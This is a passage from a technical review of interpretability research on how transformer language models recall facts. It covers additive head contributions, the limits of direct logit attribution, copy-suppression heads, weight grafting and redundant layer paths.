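Some of this turnover probably comes from the sorting rule. A relation-answer head has to contribute to more than 10% of a relation's facts, and each relation had only 12 to 20 facts. With 14 facts and one-token answers, a head that helps with one fact is labeled a fact-answer head, and helping with a second makes it a relation-answer head. Hakimi and colleagues found the same overall trends with other reasonable thresholds, but this doesn't make the label of any one head more reliable.

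In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) used categories closer to those of Chughtai and colleagues and found less change in the mixed class as a whole. They continued training small models on invented biographies. In GPT-2 small and medium, the share of mover heads grew from almost zero and the share of relation heads fell until a turning point in training, while the share of mixed heads stayed steady throughout. The study doesn't follow individual heads, so different heads could have been mixed at different times.

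## What "additive" means and how far the contributions add

Contributions to a logit sum in any transformer on any prompt, so Chughtai and colleagues mean something narrower when they call factual recall additive. They set three conditions:

- Several components each directly raise the logit of the right answer relative to the average logit, and they do so independently.
- The components differ in kind, so that each raises a noticeably different set of other tokens.
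- Their contributions reinforce each other on the right answer, even if a single component would rank another token first.

### From divisibility to the Colosseum

Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model that must determine whether a whole number is divisible by 6. The model could memorise the multiples of 6. Alternatively, one circuit could add 1 to the score for "true" when the number is divisible by 2, and a separate circuit could add 1 when it is divisible by 3, with the score for "false" fixed at 1.5. The score for "true" is then higher only when the number is divisible by 6, although neither circuit detects divisibility by 6 on its own. For example, 12 scores 2, so the model answers "true", while 4 and 9 each score 1, so it answers "false".

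If both circuits tested for divisibility by 2, the number 4 would score 2 and the model would get it wrong. Adding a second identical component only increases the model's confidence, because doubling every score doubles the gaps between scores without changing their ranking. The definition therefore requires the components to differ.

The same arithmetic applies to the Colosseum prompt. The logits below are invented, and the percentages come from applying the softmax function to these three tokens' logits alone.

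| Token | Subject pathway | Relation pathway | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 (49%) | 2 (36%) | 5 (82%) |
| Rome | 3 (49%) | 0 (5%) | 3 (11%) |
| Spain | 0 (2%) | 2.5 (59%) | 2.5 (7%) |

The subject pathway gives Italy and Rome the same logit, and the relation pathway gives Spain a slightly higher logit than Italy. In the sum, Italy leads Rome by 2, entirely because of the relation pathway. Italy leads Spain by 2.5 because its lead of 3 in the subject pathway more than offsets its deficit of 0.5 in the relation pathway. Adding logits is equivalent to multiplying the two pathways' probabilities for each token and rescaling the results to sum to 100%, so a token needs a reasonable score from both pathways to do well.

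Doubling either pathway alone wouldn't put Italy ahead. With two copies of the subject pathway, Italy and Rome would still be tied at just under 50% each. With two copies of the relation pathway, Italy would fall from 36% to 27%, because Spain's lead would double.

The condition about reinforcement allows for components that rank another token first on their own, but it doesn't require any. Many subject heads already favour the right answer, as the head that writes "tennis" for Roger Federer does. Adding relation heads to such a head would satisfy the definition even if the subject head could have answered alone. Chughtai and colleagues also make the stronger claim that most of the mechanisms can't do the task alone. The evidence for this is good for relation heads and for the MLP layers at the final position, which mostly have the same effect for every subject, but it is less clear for subject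 heads.

### Shares of the answer's logit

Chughtai and colleagues estimated each mechanism's average contribution to the logit of the right answer across their whole dataset in Pythia-2.8b. Subject heads supplied 18%, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and the MLP layers 30%. (The figures total 99%, presumably because of rounding.) No mechanism dominates, as one would expect if several pathways contribute.

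The calculation leaves out several suppressing components, and the paper doesn't report how many there were or how much they lowered the logit. The shares therefore seem to be fractions of the total upward contribution rather than of the final logit. For example, if the upward contributions totaled 12 and the suppressing components subtracted 4, a mechanism that added 3 would account for 25% of the upward contributions but 37.5% of the final logit.

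A mechanism's share of the answer's logit also doesn't measure how much it helps the model choose that answer over others. In the invented sum, the relation pathway supplies 2 of Italy's 5 points, or 40%, but it accounts for all of Italy's lead over Rome and reduces Italy's lead over Spain. Chughtai and colleagues list as a limitation that they don't try to quantify the importance of each mechanism, so their percentages are best read as a sign that all four matter.

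The rankings of wrong answers also give some support. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", football came first, golf third, baseball fourth and hockey sixth, while "quarterback" came fifth and "NFL" 24th. For the university where Alan Turing is a professor, Manchester came first, followed by Cambridge and Edinburgh, and "Bletchley Park" came 30th. Answers that fit the relation generally ranked above answers that fit only the subject, but both kinds ranked high, as expected if subject heads misfire. However, rankings reflect only the total, so a claim about several independent contributions depends on the method used to split up that total.

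### What normalisation does to the sum

Direct logit attribution holds the divisor in the last layer normalisation fixed, which introduces an error. Let T be the total push towards "Italy" before the division, c the part of it that comes from one head, σ the divisor in the full run, and σ′ the divisor that the model would compute without that head. Then

attributed effect = c/σ

true direct effect = T/σ − (T − c)/σ′

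and the attributed effect exceeds the true one by

(T − c) × (1/σ′ − 1/σ)

As an invented example, suppose all components together contribute T = 10 to a logit before normalization, one head contributes c = 2 of that, and removing the head changes the divisor from σ = 2 to σ′ = 1.8. The head's attributed contribution is 1.0, but removing its output would lower the logit by only 0.56. The error can be large because it scales with T − c, the total contribution of the other components, so a small change in the divisor can affect the logit as much as a single head does.

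Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 stretches of ordinary text. The average gap between the attributed and the true direct effect was 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). They then replaced the varying divisor in each normalisation layer with a constant, one layer at a time, and continued training so that the model could adjust. The gap in the resulting model was exactly zero. A control model given the same extra training but with its normalisation kept had a gap of 58%, so the extra training doesn't explain the improvement.

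The size of each head's contribution is thus uncertain, but the ranking of answers is much more reliable. The divisor is the same for "Italy", "Rome" and "Spain", so changing it scales the gaps between their scores without reversing any (apart from a constant offset that the model learns for each token). The models without varying divisors predicted text almost as well as the originals. On a filtered collection of text, their loss was between about 0.03 and 0.1 higher than that of the best comparison model of the same size. Models of the GPT-2 family therefore seem to have little need for a varying divisor, and one could repeat the factual-recall experiments on a model in which the contributions add exactly.

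### Contributions that later heads erase

A more awkward problem arises when one component removes what another has written. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a small model with four layers. They tracked how much of a head's output remained in the residual stream by

projection ratio = (a · b) / |b|²

where b is the head's output and a is the residual stream at a later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is still fully there, and a ratio of 0 means that it has gone.

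For head 2 in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer's attention heads acted, then fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 2, together removing about 90% of its output. When the researchers blocked those six heads from reading head 2's output, the ratio stayed at 0.91, so the six heads were removing what they read.

Direct logit attribution still credits the early head with its full contribution to the logits. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and attribution showed the early head favouring "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues then fed that head unrelated text instead of the prompt, using 300 random samples. The head favoured "bottom" just as much, so this preference did not depend on the prompt. The same swap greatly changed the attributions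 of the other heads they tested, as expected for heads that respond to the prompt.

This affects the condition that several components raise the right answer. If one head adds 2 to the logit for "Italy" and later heads subtract it again, attribution will count the first head as a positive contributor, while the later heads may be among the suppressing components that Chughtai and colleagues left out. Ablating the first head's direct path to the logits wouldn't reveal the problem either, because that experiment keeps every other component at its original value. The later heads would still subtract 2, and the logit for "Italy" would fall.

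There are reasons to think this doesn't undo the results for Pythia-2.8b. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one tiny model, and that head pushed in the same direction on any text. The outputs of subject and relation heads change with the prompt and fit the task, which accidental alignment wouldn't produce so often. But the size of the effect in larger models is unknown, and the proper check is to measure how much of each head's output remains at the last layer.

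The shares also leave out the early MLP layers that enrich the subject because these layers have no direct effect, but the 18% share for subject heads depends on them.

### A chain that looks like a sum

Independence is harder to establish than the rest of the definition, as a small change to the divisibility example shows. Suppose one circuit still adds 1 for numbers divisible by 2, but the other now reads the first one's output and adds 1 only if the number is divisible by both 2 and 3. The model still answers every question correctly, and for the number 12, attribution still gives 1 from each circuit. But the second circuit now depends on the first, so disabling the first would remove both contributions.

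The two designs differ only on other inputs and under intervention. For the number 9, the original second circuit adds 1 and the altered circuit adds nothing. Telling a sum from a chain therefore requires changing one part of the input and checking whether the other contribution also changes.

Chughtai and colleagues tested whether components depend on the subject by swapping their outputs between prompts about different subjects. The results mostly supported independence for the relation heads, but not for the MLP layers at the final position in some relations, where the serial account of recall could hold. If those layers also respond to the relation heads, two of the four mechanisms would form a chain on the relation side. The logit shares would not reveal either possibility.

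Adding contributions together might in principle let a model answer some questions that seem to need several steps in sequence. Chughtai and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that additivity could explain how a model completes "The largest church in the world is located in the city of" in a single pass, although a person would first identify the church and then its city. Such a shortcut is risky, because Yu and colleagues found that on prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the intermediate answer, "Maria", often scored higher than the right one.

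### Common words in small models

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8b, but they also looked at the sport and country relations in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, and found subject, relation and mixed heads in all of them. The mechanisms are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model. However, all of these models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and relation heads behaved differently in Pythia-6.9b than in Pythia-2.8b.

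The choice of facts probably matters more. Most of the answers are common words, such as the names of sports and countries, and heads that handle several topics tend to write common words more strongly than rare ones. Chughtai and colleagues say the additive picture also holds for less common kinds of answer, but that individual components' contributions are often harder to see there.

The researchers also left out prompts with more than one acceptable answer. "The Eiffel Tower is in" could continue with "Paris" or "France", and "football" and "soccer" can name the same sport. They also tried to avoid facts where the model can copy the answer from the subject's name. These choices are sensible for studying a mechanism, but they select facts whose relation clearly picks out one type of answer, and adding two contributions works best for those facts.

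### Components that subtract

The contributions that matter have so far mostly pushed towards the right answer. Some of the best evidence that models also rely on subtraction comes from prompts that contradict a fact. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B about 10,000 prompts each, of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" from its weights or copy "Google" from the prompt. GPT-2 small ranked the copied word above the recalled one in 96% of cases.

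For each component, they subtracted its push towards "Apple" from its push towards "Google". Several heads in GPT-2 small strongly favoured the copied word. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 accounted for 33% and 37% of the total push towards the fact. Both attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit, by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head did. They did not seem to be reading "Apple" from "iPhone", since the logit they gave to "Apple" was below the average for their layers. Ablating both heads cut the share of factual answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

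Lowering a wrong answer's logit can make the right answer win even if the right answer's own logit doesn't rise. Suppose the right answer, "Apple", has a logit of 5 and "Google" has 8. Between the two, "Apple" gets about 5% of the probability. Subtracting 4 from the logit of "Google" raises that share to 73%.

Heads that lower wrong answers don't fit the definition of additivity. It requires a component to raise the right answer relative to the average logit, and lowering one token out of about 50,000 barely moves the average. A head that lowers "Google" by 4 would therefore have a logit share near zero, even though it changes the model's answer.

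Ortu and colleagues also strengthened the effect by multiplying the attention weight from the final position to "Google" by five in those two heads, leaving every other weight unchanged. Because a head's output is a sum over the tokens it attends to, this multiplies the head's contribution from that word by five. The share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

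These heads seem to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that a model only had to repeat it. If the heads suppressed only false answers, strengthening them should not have reduced accuracy. But the share of correct answers fell steadily as the attention weight rose. With the weight multiplied by ten, both models answered correctly less than 70% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B's wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

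With the weight multiplied by ten, most of GPT-2 small's correct answers came from prompts in which the subject's name contained the answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". These made up 62% of the prompts, and the model gave the factual answer on 71% of them. On the rest, it gave the factual answer 23% of the time and neither candidate 45% of the time. Suppressing "Google" lets the next strongest candidate through, which is the fact only if some other component has already raised it.

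The pattern may not carry over to newer models. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B after correcting the dataset, since GPT-2 small had failed to rank the true answer first in almost half of its original prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B they found only one head that strongly favoured the copied word, and support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching that head off, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the computation is less concentrated in this model or the logit lens misses part of it. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because about half of the two answers' logits appeared only in the last layer.

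The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the heads, and the repeated sentence strongly encouraged copying. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced it with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone? Answer:", GPT-2 small gave the fact in about half of the cases where it gave either candidate, up from 5%.

A prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" contains no rival country to copy, so heads that suppress copying probably do little. The suppressing components that Chughtai and colleagues left out must be doing something else, since they lower the right answer itself. Still, Campregher and colleagues' results give a reason to be careful with averages over many facts. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 favoured the copied answer when the answer was a place and the true answer when it was a language. Its average effect across the dataset was near zero, at 0.03, but the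 effect typically varied by 0.78 from prompt to prompt. A head like this would add on some facts and subtract on others, and a single average share would hide both.

### Why training might favour sums

Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models learn to recall facts additively because several simple circuits that each supply partial evidence may be easier to learn than one circuit that has to identify the relation, select the matching attribute and then write it. Each simple circuit would need fewer steps in sequence. They cite earlier work on small networks trained on artificial tasks as support.

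They also think that the softmax function makes partial evidence easy to combine, because it exaggerates differences between logits. A pathway can push towards some wrong answers without doing much harm to the prediction, as long as the pathways all push towards the right one. In the invented Colosseum example, doubling all the logits would raise Italy from 82% to 98%, and Rome would fall from 11% to 2% even though the subject pathway would now push twice as hard towards it. This would explain why, even after training, the subject heads still write "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country.

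The guess is plausible for facts like these, but it depends on the contributions raising different wrong tokens. When two relations share a type of answer, as birthplace and place of death do, the contributions could raise the same wrong city, and doubling the logits would only make the model more confident in it.

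## Two pathways that can each carry the answer

Two pathways are parallel if each can produce the answer without the other, and additive if their contributions to the logits sum. Chughtai and colleagues' account of additive recall leaves open how much of the answer each pathway could produce alone.

Either property can hold without the other. Suppose the logit of "Italy" is 3 below that of its strongest rival when neither pathway is active. The table gives Italy's lead over that rival in three invented models.

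| Model | Neither pathway | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive but not parallel | −3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Parallel but not additive | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Parallel and additive | −3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

In the additive model, each pathway adds 2 and the pair adds 4, but Italy comes first only when both are active. The earlier Colosseum example with invented logits works this way, since its subject pathway left Italy tied with Rome and its relation pathway scored Spain above Italy. In the parallel model, each pathway adds 5 alone, and the pair also adds 5. This could happen if a late component raises "Italy" only when the residual stream doesn't already favour it. In the last model, the pair adds 10.

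The last two models answer correctly under the same conditions, so counting right answers can't distinguish them. An experimenter has to measure the lead in all four conditions. Direct logit attribution can't provide these measurements because it divides up a single run in which both pathways are active.

### Grafting new weights into an old model

One way to isolate a pathway is to train a model on new facts and then use the updated weights in only one part of it. Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction* with fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on new text. The original model can't recall the new facts and the fine-tuned copy can, so if a hybrid of the two gives the right answer, that answer must come from the fine-tuned weights.

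They used four small models: Llama 3.2 1B, GPT-2 XL, Gemma 1.1 2B and Pythia-2.8b. For the main dataset, they invented 1,000 films and assigned real actors to them. Five templates turned each film into a short article, and five more turned it into a question or a single sentence. This gave just under 10,000 training examples. They then tested prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", where the subject is the first actor and the attribute is the co-star from the invented film.

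Their method, dynamic weight grafting, processes the prompt one token at a time. For each token t and each component c, such as one matrix of an MLP layer, a mask γ determines which weights the model uses:

weights of c at token t = pretrained weights if γ = 0, fine-tuned weights if γ = 1

At each token, the algorithm loads the fine-tuned weights for the components that the mask selects and runs the token through all the layers. It stores the token's keys and values, the vectors that later tokens use to decide where to attend and what to copy, then restores the pretrained weights and moves to the next token. The stored vectors don't change afterwards, so if the fine-tuned weights process a name, later tokens can still use what those weights wrote, even if pretrained weights process the rest of the prompt.

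Activation patching is less suited to this question because replacing the residual stream at one layer also discards what earlier layers added to it. Nief's own summary of the study gives the example of the final token, where a patch in an early layer may overwrite information that helps attention choose its sources, and a patch in a late layer may remove information that attention has already brought in. Grafting keeps the incoming vector and changes only how the layer processes it.

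### Subject only, last token only, and both

The simplest experiments grafted every layer at some tokens and none at the others. An answer counted as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five highest-ranked tokens.

Grafting at both the subject and the last token recovered all or nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy in all four models. Grafting everywhere except those two sites left accuracy near zero, about the same as the pretrained model's. At least one of the two sites is therefore necessary in this setting.

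Fine-tuned weights at one site alone were sometimes enough. Gemma reached 53% with them at the last token only, compared with 100% for the fully fine-tuned model, and GPT-2 XL reached 28% with them at the subject only. The last-token pathway was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. GPT-2 XL seemed to have the strongest subject pathway, and Nief and colleagues think this may be because it has more layers. They found similar patterns with invented actors, and with real films whose casts they shuffled so that the new facts contradicted old ones.

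The subject alone can be enough because the pretrained model can already extract attributes from a subject. The fine-tuned layers add the co-star's name to the representation of "Brad Pitt", and heads at the final position can extract it much as they would any other attribute, even though they were never trained on the new fact.

The last token can suffice because fine-tuned layers at the final position can receive the actor's identity and produce the co-star from it, much as in the serial account of recall. The vector at "Pitt" provides that identity but contains no information about the invented film.

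A transformer applies the same weights at every token, which probably helps both pathways form. If fine-tuning changes an MLP layer so that it produces the co-star in response to Brad Pitt's name, the change may work both at the name itself and at the final position once a head has copied the name there. The two pathways could therefore be one set of altered weights used in two places, rather than two stored copies of the fact. Training also doesn't penalise a model for having two ways to reach a correct prediction.

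### What the last token needs

Two further experiments tested which components at the last token recall the fact. The first relied on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained only on sentences with Werner Herzog before Nicolas Cage fails when the prompt names Cage and asks for Herzog. Nief and colleagues trained one model on a single order and another on both, so both learned how to answer this kind of question but only the second learned the reversed facts. They then grafted parts of the second model into the first at the last token.

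In Gemma and Llama, the weights of the MLP layers and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the performance. The output matrices convert what the attention heads have read into what they write to the residual stream. Grafting the MLP layers without the output matrices reduced accuracy by 29% in Gemma and 41% in Llama. The weights that determine which tokens the heads attend to made little difference once the model had learned the form of the question.

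The second experiment combined weights from three models: a pretrained model, a copy fine-tuned on film facts about other people, and a copy fine-tuned on the tested facts. Only the output matrices and MLP layers at the last token, in the upper half of the network, came from the copy fine-tuned on the tested facts. When the attention weights at both the subject and the last token came from the copy fine-tuned on other people, the hybrid reached 63% in Gemma and 34% in Llama. This is strong evidence that late layers can recall a fact without an enriched subject, because no weights trained on that fact had processed the subject.

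The two sites don't always account for all of the recall. In Pythia and GPT-2 XL, grafting everywhere except the subject worked much better than grafting at the last token alone. The tokens in between may recall part of the fact, which the final position then reads. That would match what Yu and colleagues found at the relation tokens, but Nief and colleagues didn't investigate it.

### How strong each pathway is alone

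Counting the right name as a success whenever it is among the top five tokens is a lenient test. Nief and colleagues chose it because a model may reasonably continue the prompt with a film title or a word like "the", and because one name can begin with several different tokens. But it also accepts answers that the model would almost never give. In the five random cases they list where Gemma used fine-tuned weights at the last token only, the right name was among the top five in four and came first in one. In another, "John" had a probability of 90%, and the right name, "Uta", counted as a success at 0.8%. When the right name had to rank first, each pathway alone did worse.

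The strength of each pathway also depends on the training recipe. The main models trained hard on a narrow set of texts and lost some of their other abilities. When the researchers cut the learning rate to a tenth, removed weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and mixed in ordinary text, the overall pattern remained, but each pathway alone became weaker. Nief also describes training Gemma on more natural material: twenty Wikipedia articles about films released after the model, with five rewrites of each. The subject and last token together again recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, but each alone recovered less than it had with the invented films.

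A hybrid can also fail for reasons unrelated to the pathway, since its pretrained layers have to use vectors from fine-tuned layers and vice versa. Its successes are therefore more informative than its failures. They show that the two pathways are parallel for some newly learned facts, up to about half in the best case, and that other facts need both.

These experiments don't show whether the pathways add. The four grafts (neither site, the subject, the last token and both) correspond to the four columns of the table of invented models, but Nief and colleagues scored them by accuracy and by the rank of the right name. Gemma's jump from 53% to nearly 100% would be expected if the two contributions summed, but it would also occur if some facts had a working pathway only at the subject and others only at the last token. Measuring the co-star's logit lead in the same four grafts would directly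 test whether the pathways add.

### Two pathways for a year

Niwa and colleagues did measure the sum in their study of facts that change over time, using the same four models as in their test of relation-sensitive heads. For example, the answer to "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but changing the year to 2020 makes it Juventus. They kept only facts that a model answered correctly for at least two years with different answers.

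Attention knockout in windows of nine layers tested which tokens must attend to the year. Blocking attention from the subject tokens to the year hurt recall in the early-to-middle layers, and blocking it from the final position hurt recall from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from the relation tokens mattered much less. The year therefore reaches the final position by two main pathways, one through the subject's vector and one direct. Both pathways carry only the year, not the whole fact, and they may share heads and MLP layers.

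To study the subject pathway, the researchers copied the vector at the last subject token from a prompt about one year into the same prompt about another. If the vector came from the 2010 prompt, the logit of "Real Madrid" would rise, that of "Juventus" would fall, and those of Ronaldo's other clubs would hardly change. To check whether this effect came from a general signal for "2010" that the model adds to every subject, they estimated such a signal from other subjects and added it to the original vector instead. It recovered at most 10% of the logit difference between the two answers, whereas the copied vector recovered 24 to 38%. Most of the change is therefore specific to the subject, so enrichment already depends on the year when the year comes first.

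The direct pathway depends on the MLP layers at the final position. Niwa and colleagues took what the heads there read from the year in one prompt, subtracted what they read in the other, and added the difference to the second run in every layer. With D as the lead of the first year's answer over the second year's, they measured

recovery = (D after the change − D in the second run) / (D in the first run − D in the second run)

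A recovery of 0 means nothing changed, and a recovery of 1 means the answer shifted completely. The MLP layers' response accounted for a recovery of 0.37 to 0.49. When the researchers held those layers' outputs at their original values, the recovery was 0.01 or less. The information the heads bring from "2010" hardly favours any club until the MLP layers transform it. Direct logit attribution places the preference for a club in a band of upper layers.

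Like a fixed push from the relation, a push that depends only on the year can't select the right answer among others of the same kind for every subject, so the model has to combine the year with the player. The subject pathway does this at the player's name, and the direct pathway probably does it in the upper MLP layers, which receive both. If the outputs of the two pathways add, each would therefore already depend on the combination of player and year.

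### Testing the sum

To test for addition, Niwa and colleagues blocked attention to the year from every later token in all layers, apart from the tokens that each condition allowed:

- In "none", no later token could read the year.
- In "subject only", the subject tokens could read it.
- In "direct only", the final position could read it.
- In "both", the subject tokens and the final position could read it.

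In each condition, they calculated the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of an answer that is correct in another year. Subtracting the same margin under "none" gives the gain, G. Writing G_S for the average gain with the subject only, G_L for the average gain with the final position only, and G_both for the average with both, addition predicts

G_S + G_L = G_both

The architecture guarantees additivity only within a single run. The three gains come from separate runs, so one pathway's effect could easily have depended on whether the other was active.

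The table compares the two sides of the equation, then compares G_both with the gain in the unmodified model, where every token can read the year.

| Model | G_S + G_L compared with G_both | G_both as a share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | within 5% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | within 5% | 79% |
| Ministral-8B | within 5% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7% lower | 69% |

Only the gap in the DeepSeek model was statistically significant after correcting for testing four models. In that model, the two pathways together produced a slightly larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. The remaining 10 to 31% of the full gain requires other tokens, such as the relation tokens, to read the year as well.

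The equation holds less tightly for individual questions. The typical gap between its two sides was 0.05 to 0.07 logits, while the median gain with both pathways was 0.34 to 0.81, depending on the model. The gap was under 0.25 for 81 to 91% of questions, but 0.25 could be most of the gain on a question where the gain is small.

Niwa and colleagues also checked whether weakening one pathway strengthens the other. They replaced the subject tokens' vectors with the ones those tokens have when nothing can read the year, then repeated the experiment on the MLP layers at the final position. Recovery through those layers rose by 0.17 to 0.30, but it rose by the same amount when they made the replacement without adding any signal from the year. After they subtracted this rise, the direct pathway's contribution changed by between −0.045 and 0.010, and none of the changes differed reliably from zero.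 This rules out the parallel-but-not-additive model from the table of invented leads, at least for these two pathways, because in that model each pathway would contribute more when the other was missing.

### Gains and correct answers

Among questions where at least one pathway alone raised the margin, each pathway did so on its own in 73 to 82%. With a stricter threshold of 0.1 to 0.3 logits, the share was 42 to 66%. Niwa and colleagues call the pathways parallel channels, meaning that both contribute and neither replaces the other.

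This does not show that each pathway can carry the answer alone. Suppose the correct club trails its rival by 1.0 when nothing can read the year, the subject pathway adds 0.7, and the direct pathway adds 0.6. With both pathways, the correct club leads by 0.3. Both gains are positive and they sum exactly, so the question counts among the 73 to 82%, but with either pathway alone the model would still prefer the wrong club. Counting correct answers in the "subject only" and "direct only" conditions would show how often one pathway is enough. Niwa and colleagues therefore provide good evidence for addition but only indirect evidence for parallel pathways, the reverse of what weight grafting provides.

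The balance between the pathways depends on the relation. The table uses three measurements to compare questions about the position a person held with questions about an athlete's team. The ranges cover the four models.

| Measurement | Position held | Sports team |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the summed gain that comes through the subject | 64–75% | 20–46% |
| Shift in the right answer's logit from copying the subject's vector | 59–77% | 29–50% |
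| Recovery through the MLP layers at the final position | 16–23% | 43–68% |

All three measurements show the same pattern, so the difference is unlikely to be a by-product of one method. The subject's share was only 14 to 34% for the owner of a company or other asset, and about half for a person's employer. Questions that relied more on the subject in one model also tended to do so in the others, with rank correlations of 0.54 to 0.82 between pairs of models. The balance therefore seems to depend partly on the fact being recalled, though the researchers don't know which of its properties matter besides the relation.

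The study covers one English dataset and one prompt format, in which the year always comes first. If the year came after the name, the subject tokens couldn't attend to it, so the subject pathway's contribution would have to come through another pathway or be lost. Niwa and colleagues didn't test this because moving the year in English either changes the construction or produces unnatural sentences. They suggest using a language in which both orders are normal. The figures for the subject pathway also don't apply to prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", where nothing before the subject narrows down the answer.

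## Backup layers and self-repair after damage

If a model still answers "Italy" after an experimenter disables part of it, there are three possible explanations. First, several pathways may contribute in every normal run, so the intact ones still favour the answer. The two pathways that carry the year in Niwa and colleagues' prompts work this way, and weakening one didn't strengthen the other. Second, the model may have spare paths, sequences of layers that can compute the answer when an experimenter forces the computation through them. Third, later components may change their output after the damage, which is called self-repair.

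Each explanation needs a different test. Direct logit attribution on an undamaged run can show which pathways are normally active. To find a spare path, researchers reroute the computation and check whether the model still gives the same answer. To detect self-repair, they compare what later components contribute before and after an ablation.

### Spare paths through the layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for redundant paths by studying which layers have to process the tokens of a prompt's subject before the model can give the answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts that it completed correctly with a single token, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", where the answer is "German".

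To find where this processing is complete, they used an operation called "lock", which takes the subject's vectors after a chosen layer and feeds them unchanged to every higher layer. Attention heads at later tokens can still read these vectors. The earliest layer at which the locked model still answers "German" is where the subject's vectors hold enough information for this question. On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen, though for some facts it was as late as layer 15 or 20.

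These averages may be earlier than they would be for the Colosseum prompt. Most of the prompts put the relation first, so the early layers could use "mother tongue" while processing "Merkel". The few subject-first prompts showed no strong difference, except that completion came later in Llama.

A second operation, "isolate", tests which of the layers up to that point the model needs. The experimenter picks a list of layers, the first of which receives Merkel's raw embedding. Each of the others receives the output of the one before it on the list. In the skipped layers, the subject's tokens carry vectors from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English", so anything that later tokens read from those layers is about Gates. If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers.

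The researchers built each list with a greedy search, which skips as many layers as possible at each step. For Merkel, they had already found by locking that the vector was complete at layer 9. When they fed her embedding straight into layer 5, the model wrongly answered "English". Feeding it into layer 4 gave "German", so layer 4 joined the path, and the longest jump that worked from there was to layer 8. The search stops once locking the latest output gives the right answer. No layer can be removed from the resulting path, but a different path might be shorter.

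Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the upper limit at the completion layer and found a different path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The table compares these alternative paths with the primary ones. Step counts include the embedding.

| Measurement | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the path ends | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
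| Average number of steps | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
| Paths in which later tokens must read the subject along the way | 50.1% | 80.6% | 63.8% | 82.4% |

In Llama, only 33.1% of the primary paths skip a layer, so most facts pass through every layer up to the point of completion. These paths are less scattered than the paper's title suggests. In Qwen, 78.6% of the primary paths skip at least one layer. The alternative paths make much larger jumps in both models.

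Some of the extra depth of the alternative paths probably comes from the search, which always prefers the deepest layer that works. The Gates vectors also affect where the paths end. When the researchers instead filled the skipped layers with the latest vector on the path, the alternative paths had about the same number of steps but ended at layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen. The researchers suggest that the conflicting signal about Gates forces the model to compute the answer earlier. The number of steps is therefore a more reliable result than their location.

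The layers are also partly interchangeable. For about a third of facts (35.4% in Llama and 32.8% in Qwen), at least one hybrid path that joined the beginning of the primary path to the end of the alternative one worked. The search probably missed other paths because it was greedy and tried only two upper limits.

All these redundant paths still run through the subject's tokens. When the researchers completed a path and then replaced the subject's vectors in all higher layers with Gates's, the model failed on more than 94% of facts, whether the path was primary or alternative. The replacement removes "German" but also gives the heads a vector that favours "English", so the result shows only that no other source of the answer can outweigh a wrong subject. Other sources may still exist.

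The completed vector isn't always enough either. When the researchers fed it to all the layers above the completion point and put Gates's vectors in all the layers below, the model gave the right answer for 55.5% of the primary paths in Llama and 44% in Qwen. In the other cases, later tokens may have needed information about Merkel from the lower layers, or the information about Gates in those layers may have caused the error. In about 15% of all paths, later tokens needed correct information about the subject from layer 0, before the model could have looked up the attribute. The model may be copying the name itself to those tokens and doing a separate lookup there, as in the last-token pathway that Nief and colleagues isolated.

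Hochman and colleagues don't claim that the model uses the alternative paths in normal runs. The deeper layers might contribute to enrichment in those runs, or they might be leftovers from training that are useful only under this intervention. The experiment shows that these layers can transform a subject's vector correctly when given an early version of it. In a normal run, the vector they receive usually already has the answer available.

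### Backup heads

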